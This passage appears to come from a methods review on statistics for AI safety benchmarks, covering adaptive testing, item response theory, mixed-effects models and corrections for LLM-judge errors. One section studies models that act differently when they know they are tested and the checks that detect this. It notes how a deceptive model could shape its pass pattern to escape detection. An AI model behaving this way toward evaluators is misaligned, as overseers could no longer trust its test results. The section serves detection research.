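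| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Except on HarmBench and SafetyBench, the adaptive tests used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. Much of this reduction doesn't depend on how the prompts are chosen. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, which would also be a reduction of over 99%, so the benefit of adaptive selection there was needing 6 prompts instead of a few dozen. The benefit lasted longer on Anthropic Red Team, where random selection caught up only beyond 260 prompts.

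The method failed on SafetyBench. The problem was probably the choice of prompts, because abilities estimated from random prompts ranked the models well. The fitted discriminations were probably unreliable, since only 19 models were left for calibration.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen prompts could replace HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, using 97–99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. The errors in the estimated scores were 18–34% smaller than with ten random prompts. This advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 prompts, and at 50, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average of all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed, 25 adaptively chosen prompts were about as accurate as 55 random ones.

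The savings are worth more when a test is expensive to run. Spagliardi and colleagues spent only about $100 to collect roughly 370,000 responses from 29 models on both multiple-choice benchmarks. Human judging and long agent tasks cost far more, but calibrating the prompts first requires paying for full results from dozens of models.

Short tests are also too imprecise for close comparisons. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fixed 25-prompt test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random prompts. Both errors are larger than the 4-point gap between models A and B. A few dozen prompts also can't rule out rare failures. Even if a model passed 25 random prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, by the rule of three.

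### Two results for HarmBench

On HarmBench, one study found that adaptive selection beat random selection and the other found no benefit. Their designs differed in several ways:

| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Spagliardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 296 | 400 |
| Models | About 170 | 77 |
| Held-out models in each split | A quarter, about 40 | 10 |
| Main criterion | Error in the estimated score | Rank correlation |
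| Result | Smaller error with ten adaptive prompts | Random as good with 17 prompts |

The criterion may explain much of the disagreement. Ranking models is easy when their pass rates are far apart. In HELM Safety's HarmBench results, models with downloadable weights averaged 51% and closed models 78%. If pass rates had a standard deviation of 25 points across models, pass rates on 17 random prompts would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the true rates, close to the observed 0.92. Adaptive selection could then improve the ranking only slightly, even if it gave a more accurate score. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that HarmBench is easy to shorten because the models differ little, but small differences would normally make a ranking harder to reproduce.

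*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks in general, found that choosing prompts by their information did not reliably beat random selection at reproducing a full ranking, because any reasonable subset already did well.

The prompts differed as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 prompts, of which 196 were direct requests. HarmBench has 100 embedded requests, which would account for the rest, so the study apparently left out the copyright prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues kept all 400 prompts and fitted a single ability to them, so their adaptive test could have chosen prompts that were informative about copyright but not about other refusals.

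Problems with fitting may also have contributed. Spagliardi and colleagues used the same software as Stewart and colleagues, whose two-parameter model with one ability predicted held-out HarmBench results much worse than the Rasch model did. It also fitted the training data worse. Since the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, the software had probably not found the best parameter values. To settle the matter, researchers would need to run both selection methods on the same prompts and models and report both criteria.

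### Can unusual responses reveal a model that behaves differently under test?

A model might behave more safely during a test than in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this sandbagging, a term that more often means hiding a capability. They created examples by telling models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to requests in the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

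They then calculated the person-fit statistic on 196 HarmBench prompts and flagged any run with an unusually improbable pattern of passes and failures. They set the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate, meaning it would flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
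| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective caution is easier to detect because the model passes some hard prompts while still failing easier ones. A model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. To catch it, the researchers compared the model's estimated ability on 40 prompts with an earlier estimate, and this check flagged 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type, but their combined false-positive rate must be at least 10% and is probably higher.

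A 10% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. If 5 of 100 models sandbagged selectively, the person-fit check would flag about 5 of them and 9 or 10 honest models. An improbable pattern could also have a harmless cause, such as unusual training or a filter that blocks one topic. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by rerunning the prompts without any sign of a test.

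The researchers tested only models that had been told to act this way, which is the main limitation. A model trained to deceive evaluators might vary its behaviour in ways that are harder to detect. If it could judge how difficult each prompt was, it could pass the easy and medium ones and fail only the hardest, which would look like the normal pattern of a safer model. Checking against an earlier ability estimate would not help if the model had also deceived the earlier test.

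A third check compares a model's individual responses with stored ones from the same model to see whether the provider has replaced or changed it. With 500 prompts per model, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Repeated collections from the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rechecked differed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA prompts. One model's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of prompts, which the researchers treat as clear evidence of a change. The 25% median makes that evidence weaker than it first appears.

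### One response per prompt

The 25% disagreement between runs on TruthfulQA also shows how noisy a single response can be. At that rate, the average variance within a prompt is 0.125. The total variance of a pass-fail result is at most 0.25, so at least half of it is noise between runs. On Do-Not-Answer, repeated collections disagreed on only 2.8% of prompts. Both figures are for temperature zero. The difference probably comes largely from the judge, since TruthfulQA's judge can flip a result between pass and fail when a similarity score changes slightly.

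This noise has little effect on estimates of a model's overall ability, because it averages out over hundreds of prompts. Over TruthfulQA's 817 prompts, it adds a standard error of only about 1.2 percentage points to the pass rate. The three factors come from these overall abilities, so repeated runs would probably not change them much.

Analyses of individual prompts are more vulnerable to noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated results in which a single ability determined how safe each model was. The main dimension explained only 24% of the variance with one run per prompt, and 73% with ten. So noise can make a one-dimensional benchmark look more complicated than it is. It also makes each prompt's discrimination harder to estimate, and adaptive tests depend on those estimates.

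### Related models and new models

The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, 19 from Mistral and several dated versions of the same OpenAI models. Two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. Related models tend to fail the same prompts, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A random split also puts closely related models in both the calibration and test groups, which makes a short test look better than it would on a new model family.

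Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Their 61 configurations came from only 16 models, most of them run at several temperature settings. When they refitted the data with one configuration per model, the ability ranking hardly changed. But predictions were less accurate for new model families. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. For randomly held-out results, item response theory scored 0.94, and a simple table of each prompt's average pass rate in each language scored 0.89. When they held out a whole family, item response theory scored 0.83 and the table scored 0.86. This is a harsh test, because the statistical model presumably had no responses from which to estimate the new family's abilities, whereas an adaptive test would have at least a few.

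Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the prompts' difficulty and discrimination also depend on which models were evaluated. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI models' abilities may be skewed or clustered, which can make methods developed for human tests less reliable. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which used only nine reference models, adding discriminations and other parameters to the Rasch model did not consistently improve predictions of held-out results. Many of the fitted discriminations reached the limits the researchers had set.

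A developer may learn little about a new model from a short test calibrated on older ones. The newest Anthropic models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cohort are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. If a much safer model passes every prompt that used to separate weaker models, a ten-prompt test can show only that its ability is high. The developer would then need harder prompts, and results from enough comparably safe models to calibrate those prompts.

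## When do the three methods rank models differently?

When every model answers the same prompts equally often, the average pass rate, the simplest mixed-effects logistic model and the Rasch model rank the models in the same order. The rankings can differ if the models answer different prompts, or if the statistical model gives some passes more weight than others.

### When the totals decide the order

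Let S(m) be the number of times model m passes and K the number of runs per prompt. Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of the model's results is

θ(m) × S(m) − K × Σ ln(1 + exp(θ(m) − b(i))) + terms without θ(m),

where the sum covers all the prompts. Which prompts the model passed affects only the terms without θ(m), so it can't affect the ability estimate. The best estimate is the ability at which the slope is zero:

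S(m) = K × Σ p(m,i).

The right-hand side rises with ability and is the same curve for every model that answered the same prompts. Among these models, one with more passes therefore always gets a higher ability estimate.

A mixed-effects model with log-odds a(m) + u(i) needs a slightly different proof, because the software estimates all the model effects together. Its likelihood is exp(Σ a(m)S(m)) × C, where S(m) is the number of passes for model m and C stays the same if any two models swap their effects. Suppose A has more passes than B, but B has the higher fitted effect. Swapping the two effects would multiply the likelihood by exp((a(B) − a(A)) × (S(A) − S(B))), which is greater than 1, so the fitted effects can't have maximized the likelihood. The same proof works if the analyst adds template effects that all the models share. It fails if the analyst adds model-by-prompt effects or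 pools the AI models by developer, since pooling can rank a good model from a weak developer below a slightly worse one from a strong developer.

In the two-parameter model, the total no longer determines the ability, but it is still a good guide to it. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, draw attention to a neglected 1988 proof by Grayson. It shows that test-takers with higher totals have higher abilities on average, provided that a single ability explains the results and a higher ability never lowers the chance of passing any prompt. In any particular pair, the test-taker with the higher total can still have the lower ability.

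On real benchmarks, the methods mostly rank models similarly. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 on safety benchmarks, and Patel and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between ability and average score on Meta's reasoning benchmark. Still, among 77 models, a rank correlation of 0.97 can mean a typical shift of about five places.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a three-parameter model to the results of more than 3,000 AI models on capability benchmarks. Estimated ability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 on GSM8K, a maths test, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The paper emphasises the changes in rank: 23% of the models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is only 0.3% of a list of 3,000, so many of these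 moves may be between models that neither method can reliably tell apart.

### When models answer different prompts

Suppose A and B take a new test in which some prompts are easy and others are hard, and A gets mostly hard ones:

| | Pass rate on easy prompts | Pass rate on hard prompts | Share of hard prompts | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 80% | 67.6% |
| Model B | 96% | 50% | 20% | 86.8% |

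A is safer than B on both kinds of prompt, but its overall pass rate is 19 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If half of each model's prompts were hard, A would pass 79% and B 73%.

Adaptive tests create this situation by design, so a safe model and an unsafe one may both pass about half of their prompts. It can also arise by accident when a model skips prompts with images because it can't read them, or when long responses time out.

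Item response theory corrects for differences in prompt difficulty if other models' results show how hard the prompts are. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, gives a small example in which one model had the same accuracy on two language tasks but a higher estimated ability on the harder one.

A mixed-effects model can make the same correction, but only if the data show which prompts are hard. If A and B share no prompts and no other model has answered either set, random prompt effects don't help. They treat both sets as draws from the same distribution, so A's extra failures count against A, and B ranks first. Even with some overlap, partial pooling moves each prompt's estimated difficulty towards the average, so A's hard prompts look easier than they are and part of the error remains.

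A simpler remedy is to compare A and B only on prompts that both answered. If the tester knows which prompts are hard, another is to calculate a pass rate for each difficulty level and average these rates with the same weights for both models.

An adjusted ranking can still be unreliable. When Patel and colleagues treated the responses that GPT-5.4 lost to technical failures as missing, they estimated its ability at 1.23 at the highest reasoning setting and 1.21 at the next one down. But most of their 95% intervals extend about 0.05 to either side, and they warn against reading much into gaps below about 0.1, so the data don't show which setting is better.

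### When models have different weak spots

Suppose two other models, C and D, answer the same 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, with many runs of each. C passes 99% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones. D passes 95% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. D has the higher overall pass rate, 77.5% compared with 74.5%.

C, however, has the higher average log-odds, 2.30 compared with 1.67, because log-odds stretch differences near 100%. A mixed-effects model with model-by-prompt effects would therefore give C the higher coefficient. The analyst has to convert the estimates for these particular prompts back into pass rates to recover D's lead. If the analyst instead drew new prompt effects from a single distribution, C would stay ahead, because that distribution would not account for C's results varying more with difficulty than D's.

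Either order can be right, depending on the requests. C also has the higher pass rate if more than 71% of them are easy, so a buyer would need to know what share of easy requests to expect. Reporting the two groups of prompts separately gives the buyer more information than either average.

### When some passes count more than others

In the two-parameter model, the best ability estimate satisfies

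Σ a(i) × y(m,i) = Σ a(i) × p(m,i).

The left-hand side is the sum of passes, each weighted by discrimination. *Microstate Response Model* (2026), a paper on the theory of test scores, derives the same weights and shows that they become equal under the Rasch model.

Suppose three prompts of difficulty 0 have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A model that passes only the first two has a weighted total of 1, and a model that passes only the third has a weighted total of 2. With a standard normal prior, their estimated abilities are −0.24 and 0.24, so the second model ranks higher even though its pass rate is 33% and the first model's is 67%. Weights this unequal are realistic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a tenfold spread in discriminations, which means one pass can count as much as ten others.

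When two models answer the same questions, a correct answer to a harder question counts for more only if that question also has a higher discrimination. Li and colleagues describe two models that both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. They explain that the first model did better on hard questions, which are stronger evidence of ability. This explanation works because, as they report, the hard questions also had higher discriminations.

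A guessing parameter reduces the weight of passes on hard questions. In the three-parameter model, a pass has weight a(p − c)/(p(1 − c)), where p is the model's chance of passing and c is the chance of passing by guessing. With a = 1 and c = 25%, the weight is 0.98 if the model had a 95% chance of passing, but only 0.22 if it had a 30% chance, because the pass was then probably a guess.

The two-parameter model's rankings can look unfair. *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues, 2018) fitted the model to the answers of 63,498 students in Chile's university admission test in mathematics. Almost every student (97.7%) ranked above at least one other who had answered at least as many questions correctly, and harder ones. In one case, a student with 20 correct answers ranked above a student with 30.

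In the two-parameter model, which of two prompts is harder can depend on the ability of the AI model being tested. Suppose prompt A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and prompt B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model with an ability of 0 passes A 50% of the time and B 12% of the time, but a model with an ability of 3 passes A 82% of the time and B 98% of the time. Prompt B is therefore easier for the stronger model, despite its higher difficulty. This weakens the complaint about difficulty, but it may not convince a student who loses a university place to someone with ten fewer correct answers.

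### Should a safety evaluator want these weights?

The weights make sense if the only aim is to estimate one general tendency as precisely as possible, because prompts with ambiguous requests or erratic judges count for less. Li and colleagues also found that ability rankings were more repeatable than raw accuracy rankings. When they split each benchmark's questions into random halves and ranked the models on each half, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.981 with ability and 0.943 with raw accuracy on WinoGrande, and 0.996 and 0.994 on HellaSwag.

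But a ranking can be repeatable without measuring what the evaluator cares about. Discrimination depends on how closely a prompt's results follow the results on other prompts, regardless of how much harm a failure could do. A few models that refuse most other harmful requests might still give out a nerve agent recipe because of an odd gap in their training. That prompt would do a poor job of separating generally safe models from unsafe ones, so its discrimination would be low and failing it would barely lower a model's estimated ability.

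Preparing the data can remove such prompts. Li and colleagues dropped questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly and questions whose results correlated weakly with the total score. In a safety test, these filters could remove the prompts that reveal rare and serious failures, which the tester most needs to find.

The weights may also add little. The table gives the average probability that each statistical model assigned to the HarmBench results that Stewart and colleagues had hidden:

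| Statistical model of HarmBench | Equal discriminations | Unequal discriminations |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Separate abilities for direct, embedded and copyright prompts | 76.9% | 77.3% |

Unequal discriminations, in a one-ability version that also has a guessing parameter, improved the predictions by about half a percentage point, while separate abilities improved them by about five. A tester who wants to describe these models better should therefore start by reporting a separate pass rate for each type of prompt.

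A safety evaluator should generally not use discrimination to decide how much a failure matters. Discriminations are useful for choosing prompts for a short test, because they help determine how much information each prompt provides. For a published score, the evaluator can weight prompts by the severity of the harm and state the weights, or report the most serious prompts separately. Weighting all prompts equally is also a choice, since it makes a topic with 50 prompts count ten times as much as a topic with five.

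### When the rankings agree but the intervals don't

If model A has 90 passes out of 100 and model B has 86, all the methods that rely on totals rank A above B. They can still differ in how certain they make A's lead, just as the methods in NIST's comparison gave similar estimates with intervals of different widths.

The standard error from a Rasch model can be much smaller than the ordinary standard error of the pass rate. Suppose the model correctly estimates A's chance of passing each prompt, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.018, as in A's repeated runs. With one run of 100 prompts, the information about A's ability is 1.8, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√1.8 = 0.75. The expected pass rate on these prompts changes by 1.8 percentage points per unit of ability, so an error of 0.75 in ability corresponds to 1.3 points in the pass rate. The ordinary standard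 error of A's pass rate is 3.0 points.

The smaller figure describes A's pass rate on these 100 prompts. We can also use it to compare models on new prompts, but only if, as in the Rasch model, a prompt is equally hard for every model of the same ability.

### Choosing a method

The pass rate is the easiest of the three to explain. Sijtsma and colleagues argue that researchers and the public find a total easier to understand than a latent ability. According to *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, their critic McNeish fears that defending totals encourages people to use scores without checking that they measure anything meaningful. But an ability estimate needs the same check. A test that mixes refusals with memorised copyright text is hard to interpret whether the analyst adds up the passes or uses them to estimate an ability.

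Luettgau and colleagues compare multilevel models with conventional methods such as t-tests. They say that multilevel models are moderately difficult to set up, that a t-test takes one line of code, and that both are hard to check. They also say that conventional methods have no principled way to handle repeated or unequal sampling. That is too harsh, because averaging the runs of each prompt and clustering the standard errors deal with much of the problem.

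| | Average pass rate | Mixed-effects logistic model | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Pass rate on these prompts or on similar new ones | Log-odds for each model, which the analyst can convert to pass rates, and the spread between prompts | Ability of each model, and difficulty and discrimination of each prompt |
| Main assumptions | Independent prompts or clusters | Prompt and template effects follow the chosen distribution | One ability explains the results, and prompts work the same way for new models |
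| Data needed | One or two models, and enough clusters for a reliable interval | A few models, enough templates, and ideally repeated runs | At least dozens of models, and many more for precise discriminations |
| Weight of each pass | Equal | Equal in the simplest version | Equal in the Rasch model, otherwise unequal |
| Repeated runs | Average them within each prompt | Include them separately, with model-by-prompt effects | Average them, or add an effect for each model and prompt |
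| Missing or different prompts | Use shared prompts or fixed weights | Adjusts if models share enough prompts | Adjusts if shared prompts or models link the results |
| Ease of explanation | Easy | Moderate, after conversion to pass rates | Hard, because the scale depends on the cohort |

To compare two models on one benchmark, the tester should give both models the same prompts and report their pass rates with a paired interval for the difference, clustered by template if the prompts come from templates. Item response theory is not useful here, because two models provide far too little data to estimate each prompt's discrimination.

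When a tester compares a few models on clustered prompts, a mixed-effects model is worth the extra work, particularly if some results are missing or the tester wants to know how much the templates differ. It should include model-by-prompt effects if there are repeated runs, and the report should give pass rates as well as log-odds. The tester should also calculate the plain averages with clustered standard errors. If the two methods rank the models differently on complete data, an interaction like the one between C and D is probably the cause, and the tester should find out which prompts produce it. With only four or five templates, neither method gives much information about new ones.

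Item response theory is most useful for a large benchmark that will be used to test many models over several years. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend it when each test is expensive and later savings can cover the cost of calibrating the prompts. For a small benchmark or a single evaluation, they suggest running all the prompts instead. If only a few dozen models have full results, the Rasch model is a safer starting point because it doesn't require estimating each prompt's discrimination.

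The calibration also needs updating. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a science test, on models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 for a random split of models to 0.126 for the newer models, and the error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. An error that large would hide a 4-point gap like the one between A and B. The benchmark's owner should therefore run the full set on some new models each year and publish their pass rates beside their abilities. The owner should also give every model the most serious prompts, even if they add little information to the ranking.

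## How do a judge's mistakes change a pass rate?

All the methods so far treat each 0 and 1 as correct. But a judge can pass an unsafe response or fail a safe one. Running more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge passes the model's responses, but that rate may be far from how often the responses are safe.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The effect is easiest to follow through the unsafe rate, which is 100% minus the pass rate. A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags as unsafe. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If θ is the model's true unsafe rate, the judge correctly flags Se × θ of all responses and wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). The observed unsafe rate is the sum:

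p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, this gives:

| True unsafe rate | Observed unsafe rate | Share of flagged responses that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 62% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |
| 14% | 15.2% | 17% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 3% |

A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% looks only 1.2 times as unsafe as one with a rate of 1%, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms. The same judge distorts the comparison between models A and B much less, shrinking their 4-point gap to 3.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction at a true rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp). For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above 23%.

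Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a judge that passes everything is right 98% of the time. A judge also needs a lower false-positive rate when failures are rarer. When 0.1% of online content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

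Responses to jailbreaks are particularly hard to judge. The automated judges for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, a model with no unsafe responses would have an observed unsafe rate of 37.9%, and a model with 10% unsafe responses would have an observed rate of 42.5%. The benchmark's report warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, and the benchmark instead grades systems against a fixed reference.

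### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For an observed rate of 4.74%, the formula gives 1.74%/0.87 = 2%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to safety.

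In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate includes this uncertainty:

Var(θ) = [p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² × Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1−Se)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses used to check the judge.

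Suppose the judge flags 474 of 10,000 unrelated responses, and people check it on another 200 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones. If the tester treats the judge's error rates as exactly known, the 95% interval for the true rate of unsafe responses is 1.5% to 2.5%. Including the uncertainty about those error rates widens the interval to 0% to 4.7%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, which the tester estimated from only 6 mistakes on 200 safe responses. Judging another million responses would hardly narrow this interval. The tester would need about 6,200 labelled safe responses to make the uncertainty about specificity as small as the uncertainty from the 10,000 judged responses.

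The correction can also give impossible answers when failures are rare. If the judge had flagged only 2.5% of responses, the corrected rate would be −0.6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. A result set to zero means only that false alarms could explain everything the judge flagged.

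If a judge flags no defects, the true defect rate can't be estimated by correcting the reported one. This happened on one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions. The study's judges missed so many defects that a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%.

### Using a small human-labelled sample

When failures are rare, human labels can be more useful for measuring the model directly than for checking the judge. If people labelled 300 random responses from a model with a 2% unsafe rate, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points. In the example above, using 300 labels to check the judge, along with 10,000 judged responses, gave a margin of 2.7 points.

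In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive when a corrected judge is better than human labels alone for showing that a failure rate is below a threshold. If the true rate and the threshold are both close to 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 98.6%. If both are close to 10%, 97% is enough.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. The analyst starts with the unsafe rate in a random human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

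θ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample).

If the judge flags fewer responses in the labelled sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains unusually few unsafe responses, so the estimate goes up. The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance, and λ is close to 0 if the judge is uninformative. In the example, adding 10,000 judged responses to 300 random human labels would reduce the margin from 1.6 to about 1.3 points, the same reduction that 140 more human labels would give.

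*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on a safety judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The paper estimates how often Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses on the SafeRLHF dataset. A small sample had human labels, and a much larger one had only the judge's verdicts. The method finds the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates that make all these data most probable, but it only considers error rates within a 75% credible interval from the human-labelled sample.

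This method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. When human labels were scarce, estimating separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident verdicts reduced the error by over 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels. The method is biased if the judge's true error rates lie outside the allowed range. For a model with a 2% unsafe rate, a mistake about the false-positive rate causes 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the sensitivity.

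### When the judge errs more for some models

Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of 2%. The judge's specificity is 97% for the first but 95% for the second, whose long answers mention more dangers. The observed unsafe rates are 4.7% and 6.7%. More prompts would make this false gap look more certain. Correcting both rates with a specificity of 97% would widen the gap, giving estimates of 2.0% and 4.3%.

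*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at scoring Gemma's answers (Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
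| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only the last method clearly identified the better model, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference between them. But an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify a shared correction. On maths questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

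A judge's error rate depends partly on the style of the responses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. Combining several judges helps, but in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologies and the order of the responses influenced even the best panel.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, Claude Opus 5 as judge found harmful outcomes in 46.0% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 as judge found them in 23.6% and 19.6%. GPT-5.6 also gave lower rates than Opus 5 for two models from other developers, but only by about a quarter, compared with half for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests favouritism, but there are no human labels for these rates to show which judge was closer to the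 truth.

The wording of the judge's instructions can affect some models' results more than others'. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. On HarmBench, the harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from about 3% to 5% for GPT-4.1. The rate on copyright prompts varied by 39.6 points, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, while some in the middle swapped. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 13 models.

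False alarms also add up when an attacker tries many versions of a prompt and counts any flagged response as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, independently each time, there is a 95% chance that it flags at least one of 100 safe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 flagged responses to harmful requests, many of them from such attacks. They considered only 1,437 of the responses harmful. They did not label any responses that the automated judge had passed, so we can't tell from these data how many harmful ones it missed.

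### Estimating judge and model effects together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating the judge and the models in one regression. Their main example uses simulated data. A researcher called Florence wants to know which of two AI models answers open-ended questions better. Each model answers 50 questions, and both Florence and an AI judge score every answer from 1 to 10. The regression places the scores on a hidden continuous scale:

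position = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model.

The grader variable is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for Florence, and the model variable is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so the graders differ by 2β₁ and the models differ by 2β₂. In the simulation, the AI judge was stricter than Florence, and the first model was better than the second. The 95% credible intervals for both differences excluded zero.

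Florence tests for favouritism by adding a second AI judge, from the second model's family, and a separate effect for each combination of grader and model. The judges seem to favour models from their own families, but the credible intervals overlap, so she would need more data to be sure. She can add other terms to test whether a judge prefers long answers or scores particular questions differently.

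For pass-fail results, the same equation can give the log-odds of a failure. However, even if a judge has the same error rates for every model, the change in log-odds depends on the model's true unsafe rate. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity raises the log-odds by 0.89 for a model with a 2% unsafe rate and by 1.38 for one with a 1% rate. A grader-by-model effect could therefore look like bias against the safer model when there is none. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model would show whether the judge's error rates actually differ between models.

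The framework also needs some human scores. Without them, it can show that two AI judges disagree, but not which of them is right.

### What the three analyses do with an uncorrected error

An average pass rate counts every verdict from the judge as correct. For the 10,000 responses above, the ordinary 95% interval for the unsafe rate would be 4.3% to 5.2%, although the true rate is 2%. When two models are tested on the same prompts, a judge's mistake cancels out of the difference between their pass rates only if the judge makes the same mistake on both models' responses.

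In a mixed-effects logistic model, a judge's mistakes can bias several of the estimates. If the judge wrongly flags responses to one prompt whichever model wrote them, the estimated prompt effect makes that prompt look harder than it is. If the judge wrongly flags one model's responses because of their style, that model's estimated effect makes it look less safe than it is. Partial pooling doesn't correct these errors, because it moves the estimates towards an average that contains the same mistakes.

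Item response theory may also interpret a mis-scored prompt as difficult. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to how safe the models are, the prompt will seem to discriminate poorly as well. Suppose P is the probability that a response is really safe. The probability that the judge passes it is

(1 − Se) + (Se + Sp − 1) × P.

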